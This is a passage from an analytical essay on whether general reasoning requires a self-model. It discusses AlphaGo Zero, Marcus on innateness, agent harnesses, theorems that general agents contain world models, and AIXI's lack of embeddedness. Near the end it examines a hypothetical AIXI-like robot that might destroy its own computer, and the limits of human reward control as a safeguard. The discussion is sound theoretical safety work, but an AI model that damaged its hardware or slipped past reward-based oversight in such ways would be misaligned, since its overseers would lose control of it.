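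Hanson had made a similar point about an earlier AlphaGo. A single invention can greatly improve one company's washing machine, but it rarely transforms a nation's economy, because an economy is the sum of so many activities. He compared a Go program to a product and near-human general AI to a nation, because such an AI would need to be competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy. So a sudden leap in Go was about what he would expect from ordinary software.

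### What Go could tell them

Hanson claimed that competence across an economy requires many tools and a great deal of detailed knowledge. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without most of that detail, but Go is only one game, so its success cannot refute a claim about a whole economy. Yudkowsky called the program "an element of evidence" and did not say that it could refute Hanson's claim.

As with chess engines, how much AlphaGo Zero's success counts against the claim that general intelligence is not simple depends on the reason for the claim. If the reason is that skill in any domain depends on a large stock of special knowledge, Go was an excellent test, and the result is evidence against it. Success at one game is much weaker evidence if the reason is that an economy contains a huge number of different tasks. Hanson had given this second reason before AlphaGo Zero existed, so he wasn't changing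 the claim to escape a counterexample.

I think Hanson still gave AlphaGo Zero too little weight. Suppose an economy contains 1,000 kinds of task and each needs 50 specially built parts, or 50,000 in all. If AlphaGo Zero makes it more plausible that the typical task needs only five, it also makes a total of 5,000 more plausible. The total would be lower still if several tasks could share parts, as three board games did in AlphaZero. A narrow result can therefore bear on a general claim by changing our estimate of a quantity the claim depends on. But neither program shows whether the parts that work for shogi would also work for contract law.

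Hanson replied in the discussion that a day with a large terrorist attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but quiet days are evidence against this, and the two may cancel out. This is a good warning against updating only on dramatic events. It is a reason to temper excitement about yet another powerful tool, but it doesn't address the observation that the program improved when DeepMind removed its human knowledge.

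According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson could change his mind if he saw large, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero contained some. Silver and colleagues held the training data fixed and found that a newer kind of network added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and that combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. So architecture mattered a great deal, but these gains were within a single product, where Hanson already expected occasional leaps.

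Go's rules also give a program a perfect simulator, which most real-world tasks lack. At about 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games would take one machine more than twelve years. DeepMind fitted them into three days by using a lot of hardware. The four specialised Google chips that Yudkowsky mentioned were only for playing matches. For AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 such chips to generate the practice games. A program learning to treat patients can't practise on millions of perfectly simulated cases, so success at Go is weak evidence of how fast it would learn.

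Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about the human mind, the one system everybody accepts as broad. Yudkowsky thought that humans owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to better mental architecture, while Hanson put more weight on culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, sided with Hanson. He cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most kinds of intelligence test and beat them only at social learning. This comparison is more relevant to the dispute than any result in Go, though adult humans outperform chimpanzees on many of the other tests.

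### How blank was the slate?

Silver and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was an overstatement. He treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus found plenty of all three in AlphaGo Zero:

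- The programmers supplied the tree search. The program did not learn to look ahead.
- The network's convolutional layers look for the same patterns everywhere on the board.
- The training procedure rotates and reflects positions, because Go is symmetrical.
- The program knows the rules from the start.
- Its inputs assume a board of 19 by 19 points.

The program is therefore limited to one version of one game. Marcus thought it would probably need retraining to play on a board of another size or to try to lose, whereas a person could do either immediately.

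Marcus is right about the machinery, but a little unfair to DeepMind. He complained, correctly, that the paper's conclusions contained no hedges about other problems. But in the methods section, Silver and colleagues list the rules, scoring system, board shape and symmetries as knowledge they would have to replace for another game. They also call the approach "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information". They leave tree search off their list because it isn't knowledge about Go, while Marcus includes it because the program did not learn it. Much of the disagreement is about which of these things a system must lack to count as a blank slate.

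Tree search clearly contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without it, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. This gap probably understates search's contribution, because search also helped train the network.

Marcus also compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no built-in rules and no tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go without success and not reported the result. He offered no evidence for this suspicion, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

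### What Marcus thought other domains would need

Marcus expected different kinds of problems to need different built-in machinery. Players of the board game Diplomacy, for example, have to form coalitions, so they need to understand what other people think. Understanding language might require operations on grammatical trees, and understanding a scene might require some geometry. He proposed ten candidates for what general AI would need built in, including representations of objects, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. He later regretted leaving out time. In a debate with him, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said none of the ten had to be built in.

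The ten do not include a self-model. Marcus mentions a much longer list of possible innate human abilities by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which includes "self-concept", but leaves open whether AI needs anything similar.

A good rule from Marcus is that if a small amount of machinery is enough for one category of task, it may well be enough for other tasks in that category, but our confidence should fall as the tasks become less similar. AlphaZero's success therefore made it likely that the method would work for other two-player games with no chance and no hidden information, but it did not show that the same machinery would be enough for general intelligence.

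The same rule applies to Marcus, who says that AlphaGo illustrates the power of building in the right things. It does for Go, but the usefulness of tree search in Go doesn't show that a general reasoner needs built-in causality. Marcus largely accepts this. He calls the positive half of his case the weaker half and says that nobody really knows how general it is.

DeepMind soon tested part of it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which was not given the rules. It learned to predict what it needed for planning, such as the rewards and the best moves, and searched with those predictions. It matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had expected that handling both kinds of game would probably take more built-in machinery than either program had. MuZero had a component for learning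 a model, but it needed less knowledge of the games than AlphaZero. This showed that Marcus was wrong to treat the rules as something programmers would have to supply, but it did not refute his claim about search, because MuZero's tree search was still built in.

### What broad systems have shown since

Hanson wanted to judge by broad systems, and some now exist. After the language model GPT-3 appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that a very simple, standard architecture with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without extra training for each task, and had improved substantially when OpenAI made it bigger. He was less sure that one project was far ahead of the others, because specialised systems still beat GPT-3 at many tasks. A year later, he estimated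 that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals.

Language models are better evidence than AlphaGo Zero because they work across many subjects. Their architecture favours Yudkowsky's view, since developers did not have to build one component for poetry and another for tax advice. However, a trained network could still contain many separate skills.

The evidence from training data favours Hanson. AlphaGo Zero could generate all its practice games from a short program and the rules of Go, so the data added almost no complexity. Language models, by contrast, became broad by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing, which nobody can generate from a short program. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had expected this in 2017, pointing out that most of what anyone knows about China comes from other people, and that a general AI would be in the same position.

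But Hanson had expected the knowledge to come in a different form. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of their predictions, notes that he had been hopeful about Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand, and that language models have far surpassed it. The review still gives Hanson a slight overall advantage over Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread between projects, and he put more emphasis on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human.

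Tools and scaffolding are harder to count. Today's AI agents combine a language model with a harness, which gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls what information it receives. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues that an agent's behaviour depends on all of these as well as on the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and divided the harness into seven subsystems. Researchers had to go through hundreds of source files to map just five harnesses for *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). This looks much more like ordinary software as Hanson describes it. The companies also borrow from one another, as he would expect. *Harness Engineering* found that over ninety days some had adopted others' plugin formats and copied parts of their vocabulary word for word.

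Marcus sees the harness as support for his own view. In April 2026, after a packaging mistake exposed the code of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, he pointed to 3,167 lines of conventional code with 486 branch points in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He claimed that Claude Code is better because it combines neural networks with classical programming, and called this "massive vindication". The code does show that Anthropic uses a lot of conventional programming. But *Inside Claude Code* describes the leaked material as the code behind the command-line interface, and an interface can be long and messy without contributing much to the agent's intelligence. Marcus does not compare the same model with and without this code.

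The number of lines is also a poor guide in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games came with a harness change based on two simple ideas, preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

A better test would be to run the same model on a wide range of tasks, first with a full commercial harness and then with something like the 90-line scaffold in *Harness Engineering*. If the model did nearly as well with the small scaffold, the complexity of the harness would be weak support for Hanson, and his case would depend mainly on the training data. If it did much worse, we would also need to know whether the loss came from lacking one or two simple features or hundreds of small ones, because only hundreds would resemble the complexity he had in mind.

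## A theorem that ties world models to generality

It was hard to say whether Deep Blue or AlphaGo Zero counted against claims about general intelligence, because the people who made those claims rarely specified which systems they meant. By contrast, *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind, defines a class of agents exactly and proves that every agent in it has a world model. A world model, which is different from a self-model, is information from which one can predict how the environment changes when the agent acts. This claim about what general agents need therefore applies to an explicit class of agents, which includes some systems that most people would call narrow.

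In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent machines don't need internal representations, because a machine can keep sensing the world instead of relying on a model of it. Developers have since trained many capable agents without giving them a separate model to plan with. Richens and his co-authors asked whether such agents learn how the world behaves anyway.

### Environments, goals and agents

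The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a probability P that never changes. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a list of estimates of these probabilities, one for every combination of s, a and s′, with a limit on how wrong each estimate can be.

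The warehouse robot, unit 7, might have to use an unreliable lift. When the robot calls the lift from the loading bay, it reaches the upper floor with probability 0.3, which is one entry in the list. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose depth, n, is the number of goals in it. For example, "Go to the loading bay, get to the upper floor at the next step, then return to the bay" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer, and then its depth is that of the longest alternative.

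An agent is a rule, or policy, that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and picks an action. The main theorem assumes the policy involves no randomness. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 60 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.5 must achieve it at least 30 percent of the time. The definition depends only on what the agent achieves, so how it was built or trained doesn't matter.

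### How accurate the model must be

Theorem 1 is that the policy of any such agent fixes an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that P = 0.5 and the agent is perfect, so δ = 0. The numerator is 0.5. For goals up to depth 51, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, and the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. For goals up to depth 5,001, the bound is √(0.5/5,000) = 0.01. So this guarantee becomes ten times as tight when the goals are about a hundred times as deep. (For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, Richens and colleagues also derive a bound that shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.)

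Even an agent that performs poorly at very long tasks must contain a good world model. With δ = 0.9, it might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet goals up to depth 501 are enough to bring the bound down to 0.1.

Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent on goals up to depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible, so it needs an accurate model only of what usually happens.

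The scope of this claim comes from its proof, as Lakatos's teacher wanted. If someone found an agent that met the conditions but had no world model, the proof would have to contain a mistake.

### Reading a probability off an agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. It treats the agent as a sealed box and works by offering it a series of bets. To find out the lift's reliability from unit 7, an investigator would do the following:

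1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can press a green button first, call the lift ten times from the loading bay, and reach the upper floor at most k times. Or it can press a red button first, call the lift ten times, and reach the upper floor more than k times.
2. Note which button it presses.
3. Start with k = 0 and raise k by one each time, until the robot switches from red to green.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by ten.

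The robot can't make the lift more or less reliable. It has to return to the bay after each call, but it has as long as it likes to do so. The only decision that affects its chance of success is the choice of button, and the better button depends on P. With P = 0.3, the chances are:

| k | At most k successes (green) | More than k successes (red) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | red |
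| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | red |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | red |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | green |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | green |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate matches the true value exactly only by luck, because any P between about 0.26 and 0.36 would produce the same switch. More calls narrow this range. Each call adds two to the depth of the goal (get to the bay and call the lift, then arrive or fail to arrive) and the button adds one, so ten calls make a goal of depth 21.

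Now suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.5. It may press the worse button whenever that button's chance is at least half the better one's. At k = 2 it may press green, since 0.38 is more than half of 0.62, and at k = 3 it may still press red. At k = 1 and k = 4 it must press the better button. The switch must therefore come at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate is less precise but must still be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

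Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, whereas researchers who look for world models in neural networks usually have to examine the network's internal activity.

These goals look a lot like questions about P, and an agent that gets every such question right obviously has information about P, so the theorem may seem to prove very little. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, complain that the class of goals feels unnatural. They have a point, and the proof depends on those unnatural goals. But nobody asks the robot for a number. It only has to be good at achieving every goal up to a certain depth, including the unnatural ones.

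The goal "at most three successes in ten calls" combines 176 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since shown that less strange goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as "the lift works on the next call or fails on the next three". If P = 0.3, three failures in a row have a chance of 0.343, which makes them a better bet than one success, but four in a row have a chance of only 0.240, which makes them a worse one. A perfect agent that makes both choices reveals that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Few people would set a robot such a goal, but choosing between gambles is a normal part of planning.

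### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless for goals of depth 1. That could mean that short-sighted agents don't need a world model, or just that this proof doesn't work for them. Theorem 2 shows that the first explanation is right. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal that must come true immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limit on the value of any single transition probability.

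Suppose unit 7 wants to be on the upper floor at the next step and can take the lift or the stairs. If it takes the lift, we learn that the lift is at least as likely to work as the stairs, but not how likely either is to work. The chances could both be 0.01 or both be 0.99. The proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects, so any choice is optimal and we learn nothing from the agent's choices.

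Saying this agent has "no world model" slightly overstates the case. In an environment where actions differ, it still has to pick the best one for every possible target, which takes a good deal of comparative knowledge. But it doesn't need to know how likely anything is, and nobody could use its policy to simulate the environment.

Theorem 2 also shows that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have an implicit model, so success alone doesn't prove that it has one.

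An older theorem, published in 1970 by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, has a title that suggests a stronger result: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this were true in the ordinary sense of the words, even a thermostat would need a world model, and the requirement would apply to narrow and general systems alike.

Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't prove that a good regulator must model its environment. Under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby show that a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule. They then interpret this rule as a model in which the action for each state represents that state. But the rule could assign the same action to every state. A fan that never stops would count as a model of a room if it happened to be the room's best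 regulator, although no one could learn anything from it about how the room heats up. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, links this weakness to short-sighted goals. A constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, but not when the agent has to coordinate many steps.

### The experiment

Richens and his co-authors tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and then tried goals of depth 10 to 600.

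All of these agents broke the theorem's assumption. At every depth they failed completely on some goals, so no bound below 1 held for their failure rate across all goals. But they did well on average, and the procedure recovered reasonable models. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. As agents learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, the same rate as in Theorem 1. Here n is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate to 0.04.

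For a given agent, asking about much deeper goals made little difference to the average error. For the agents with the most experience, it was 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. What the agents had learned seems to have limited the accuracy. Ten thousand steps give very roughly 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting successes in 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

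The agents were also an odd choice for testing whether models are unavoidable, because each one built an explicit world model from its experience and planned with it. Recovering that model without access to it was a real achievement, but the experimenters already knew it was there. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that agents trained without explicit models have hidden ones, which depends on the theorem.

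Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that covers agents whose performance is uneven. It requires only a low average failure rate over the test goals and allows random choices. Its bound on the average error has one part that shrinks as the goals get deeper and another that is proportional to the average failure rate and doesn't shrink. Theorem 1 guarantees that deep enough goals can make up for any failure rate below 1, but Nayebi's version loses that guarantee because its assumption is weaker.

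Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that real agents will always be patchy. They prove that an imperfect agent must exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 if the goals are deep enough. Their proof covers only agents that choose actions from the goal and the current state, with no memory of earlier steps, and Theorem 1 needs the failure rate to hold only up to some chosen depth. Still, they are probably right that a web agent can know exactly how a login page behaves and be completely wrong about pages it never needs. They therefore certify the agent's model one transition at a time. Their certificate requires the transition's true probability as an input, so it can be used to check what an agent knows about a login page but not to find out how the page works.

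### Where a Go program falls

A perfect short-sighted agent can handle a huge variety of goals, but it never has to look beyond the next step. AlphaZero, by contrast, looks many moves ahead but has only one goal, to win. It can't take a goal as an input, so nobody can offer it the bet about the lift or an equivalent bet about Go stones. Neither Theorem 1 nor Theorem 2 covers it. Citing Go as a counterexample to Theorem 1 therefore misreads the theorem's conditions, as does citing the theorem as proof that Go programs need world models.

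Board games would be a bad counterexample anyway, because a chess engine has a world model, though it lacks a self-model. Its built-in rules specify exactly what each move does to the board.

A result by Harwood and colleagues comes closer to the case of a single goal. They consider a policy that is perfect for one reward function, meaning one fixed way of scoring the states. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment, so that all possible transition probabilities are equally plausible, then learning the perfect policy gives the observer exactly

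(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

bits of information about the environment. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. The reasoning is that there are 5²⁰ possible policies and each is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best rules out all but one share.

A full description of this environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy's 46 bits amount to about a fortieth of a bit for each. A perfect single-goal agent must contain some information about its world, but far less than a model of it. We can't derive a figure for Go from this result, because no Go program is known to be perfect and the rules of Go are nothing like a random environment. But it suggests that specialists need only fragments of the complete model that generalists need.

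### How low the line falls

This seems to support the scope reply, since the theorem doesn't cover a system with one goal. But Theorem 1 covers a much broader class of agents than its title suggests. Although it assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, the proof uses only about n goals for each transition. Nayebi puts the total for a full model on the order of n × (number of actions) × (number of states)². With 25 attempts per goal, the environment in the experiment would need about 50,000 goals, all variations on a single bet.

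A machine could be good at those 50,000 bets and nothing else. Its world would have 20 states and never change, and its builders would have written down every task in advance. Most people would call it narrow, and it would fall far short of Bakshi's definition of general intelligence, but it would still have to contain a complete world model. So when a claim is about world models, it is not enough to reply that an example is only a narrow system, because the claim covers some narrow systems.

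The choice of goals matters more than their number. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A robot could deliver parcels to 50,000 ground-floor addresses without learning how often the lift fails. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for agents that store estimates of their future rewards. When the environment has a continuous range of states, whether those estimates determine a unique world model usually depends on how well the goals cover the states, not on how many goals there are.

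More natural tasks seem to require a less complete world model. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), the goals are intentions expressed in language, and agents that achieve them must have partial world models. These models cover the states and actions that matter for those intentions and may leave out the rest. A useful assistant is more likely to have a partial model like this than to know every transition in its world.

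A defender of self-models therefore can't assume that whatever machine a critic cites falls just short of being general. To argue that a self-model is necessary, the defender has to identify the goals that require one. A fairly narrow machine might have such goals, and a fairly general one might not.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes an agent that makes no random choices and sees everything. Cifuentes drops both assumptions, but an agent that can act at random must then have a failure rate below 1/2. Otherwise it could toss a coin to choose between the red and green buttons and achieve at least half the best possible chance of success every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

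An agent with a failure rate δ below 1/2 must lean towards the better bet once the difference between the two is large enough. Suppose that P = 0.35, δ = 0.2 and the agent makes 20 attempts. It must then lean towards any bet with a chance of winning above 0.625. This means leaning towards "more than k successes" for k up to 5, and towards the opposite bet from k = 8. The last k at which it leans towards "more than k successes" is therefore 5, 6 or 7, and dividing by 20 gives an estimate of P of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

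The extension to hidden states implies that a competent agent must contain the true transition probabilities even if it sees exactly the same thing in every state. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has reached the right state often enough, and so achieve its goal without noticing. Its knowledge shows only in the first choice, when it picks the option more likely to succeed.

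The result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, an agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the hidden world. Cifuentes also notes that rewarding speed might make the theorem false. It's therefore unclear how much of the original guarantee applies to a robot with a dirty camera and a deadline.

Two other papers address what such an agent must remember. Nayebi concludes that its memory must distinguish two histories when they call for clearly different predictions and the goals test those predictions. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), nobody tells the agent which task or environment it faces. It has only its own experience to rely on, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

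### Causes, and a second kind of generality

Theorem 1 is about agents that handle new goals in the same environment. An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is about agents that keep working when the environment changes. It proves that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which is a model of what causes what.

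This takes more knowledge than achieving new goals does. Suppose unit 7 has a warning light that comes on at once when its battery overheats. In ordinary work, the robot can plan well if it knows that the heat and the light go together. But if someone disconnects the light, the robot has to know that the heat causes the light and not the reverse, or it may conclude that the battery is cool. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without knowing the direction of such a link, because the transition probabilities alone usually fit both directions.

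The causal theorem can apply to narrow systems as well as general ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theorem's setting as a single decision problem with a known objective, which the agent must solve well under a whole family of changes. The theorem could cover a program that only diagnoses pneumonia, if the program had to stay accurate in hospitals with different patients, scanners and habits. A Go program falls outside the theorem because the rules of Go never change, not because it has only one goal. "General reasoning" can mean coping with new goals or coping with new conditions, and someone who claims that it needs a self-model should specify which.

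### Information that an agent may never use

These theorems show that an outsider could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's policy, but not that the agent does so itself. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows what it contains. A gigantic version of Chollet's lookup table, with the right first action for every bet, would contain a world model in this sense, although nothing in the table predicts anything.

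This makes the conclusion easier to reconcile with Brooks's view. He rejected explicit representations that a machine consults before it acts, and an agent can satisfy Theorem 1 without one. But it can't become good at long and varied goals without somehow learning how the world works. Developers can still train agents without an explicit model, though they can't expect to avoid the difficulty of that learning.

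The outsider also needs to know what the agent is trying to do. *Math for AI safety* points out that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goal and model. If unit 7 avoids the lift, it may believe the lift is unreliable, or its goal may be easier to reach by the stairs.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to have a self-model, because its probabilities describe an environment treated as separate from the agent. Suppose the environment's state includes the charge in unit 7's battery. A robot that succeeds at enough goals involving that charge must contain information about how the battery drains, but it doesn't have to identify unit 7 as itself. The robot's route planner could also be treated as part of the environment. To succeed at bets on whether the planner will finish within ten minutes, the robot would then need some information about its own computation, even if it were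 otherwise a narrow delivery machine.

But the part of the robot that chooses between the bets would still be outside the environment. Theorem 1 assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed and don't depend on what the agent is thinking. That assumption fails when the agent has to predict events that depend on the decision it is about to make, which is the case the open-world reading of the self-model claim is about. Attempts to prove that a self-model is necessary therefore need to start with the reasoner inside the world it predicts.

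## AIXI: an ideal general reasoner that is not part of its own world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learner. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and argued that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent. It starts with no knowledge of its particular environment and can learn to act well in a huge variety of environments, yet it has no self-model. AIXI therefore seems able to refute the claim that general reasoning needs a self-model, whereas a chess engine couldn't, because it isn't general.

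### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and gets back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible by step m. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give this formula for the action at step k:

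aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The curly brackets show what each sum or maximum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- q is a program that simulates a possible environment, and U is a computer that can run any program. A program of ℓ(q) bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 12-bit program has a quarter of that. Simple environments have short programs, so they count for most.
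- The last sum includes only programs that respond to AIXI's actions a with the observations o and rewards r in question. As Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI learns by dropping programs that don't fit what has happened so far.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last step.
- The alternating maxima and sums look ahead. The formula takes the best action whenever it is AIXI's turn, and averages over the possible responses whenever it is the environment's turn.

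Deep Blue's search had a similar structure, but it assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue.

Suppose that only two programs still fit the history. In the 10-bit program, pressing a button always gives a reward of 1. In the 12-bit program, pressing it always gives a reward of −5. Not pressing it gives 0 in both. The programs' weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one step left, pressing has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so AIXI leaves the button alone. With two steps left, AIXI can press again after a good result and stop after a bad one. Pressing now has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, so AIXI presses. AIXI therefore experiments when doing so raises its expected reward, without a separate rule for curiosity.

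### How general it is

Shane Legg and Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average performance across environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ{ν} w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy, w(ν) is the weight of environment ν, and V(π, ν) is the reward the agent can expect there. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only because its formula maximises this average. Demski and Garrabrant call the corresponding proof of optimality "fairly trivial".

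Having the best average performance across environments does not guarantee that AIXI succeeds in each one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it avoids. For example, if it never risks pressing a button, it never finds out what the button does. The same paper cites Laurent Orseau's proof that in some computable environments AIXI never achieves the best possible performance, even in the long run. Simplicity also depends on the choice of U, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another.

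AIXI therefore doesn't quite satisfy Bakshi's definition of general intelligence, which requires the ability to become competent in any domain. It is still far more general than any game program.

Nothing in the formula refers to AIXI itself. Its actions enter each program from outside, like button presses on a game controller. AIXI accounts for its later choices only by assuming that it will keep choosing the best action until step m. A chess engine makes the same assumption about its later moves, without representing the machine that will make them.

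### An agent outside the world

No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has. AIXI is therefore not a real system, so strictly speaking it can't refute a claim about what real systems need.

This defence of the claim would be weak on its own. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a model in theoretical computer science that nobody intends to run but that helps explain the programs people do run. If AIXI showed how to reason well in the open world without a self-model, defenders of the claim would have to explain why every practical approximation needs one.

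The more serious problem is that AIXI is not part of its own world. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is an excellent theory of an agent in Alexei's position. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material, so it can change her.

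AIXI can't represent the possibility that it is part of its environment, as Emmy is. Every environment on its list is computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI.

AIXI is therefore not a counterexample to the open-world reading. Excluding it is not monster-barring, because the original reason for the claim concerns reasoners inside the world they predict. But AIXI counts, at least in principle, against any claim that breadth alone requires a self-model.

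### The anvil

Suppose engineers run a close approximation to AIXI on a computer in a workshop and give it a robot arm. Critics of AIXI worry that the system might drop an anvil from the workshop on its own computer to see what happens.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that such a system could learn a lot about the computer as an object, and might even predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips. But if it reasons as AIXI does, it will remain confident that damage to those chips can't corrupt its memories. It can predict that a falling anvil will crush the computer, and perhaps that rewards will then stop, but not that it will lose the ability to choose well. It makes this serious mistake because it has third-person facts about the computer but doesn't identify the computer as itself.

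According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggests having a person watch the system and control its rewards. If the reward falls whenever the arm starts to lift the anvil over the computer, the system can learn not to lift it there. This should work for dangers the trainers think of, and perhaps for similar ones, but it gives the system no reason to avoid a quite different danger, such as water leaking into the power supply.

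AIXI's defenders can fairly reply that no learner knows about every danger in advance. People who believed that an immaterial soul did their thinking still avoided falling rocks. But those people could feel pain, which protects the body even when a person's theory of the mind is wrong. People who can't feel pain often injure themselves badly.

A small change to AIXI might solve the problem. The changed version works out what it would have chosen at each past step and compares this with what its camera shows the arm doing. If the engineers first interfere with its circuits in harmless ways, it can learn that changes to the computer make the arm depart from its choices. It can then infer that a falling anvil would permanently stop its choices from controlling the arm, which would reduce its reward. It would therefore protect the computer, even though it would not believe that the computer produces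 its choices.

This agent still has a self-model of a sort, because it uses information about what it would choose. But it doesn't need to know that it is the computer on the bench. The argument works best for an ideal agent, because a real approximation makes mistakes and might later attribute them to tampering.

### Two AIXIs in one game

Suppose two AIXIs play rock-paper-scissors. Each is part of the other's environment, but neither can consider the true hypothesis about its opponent, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

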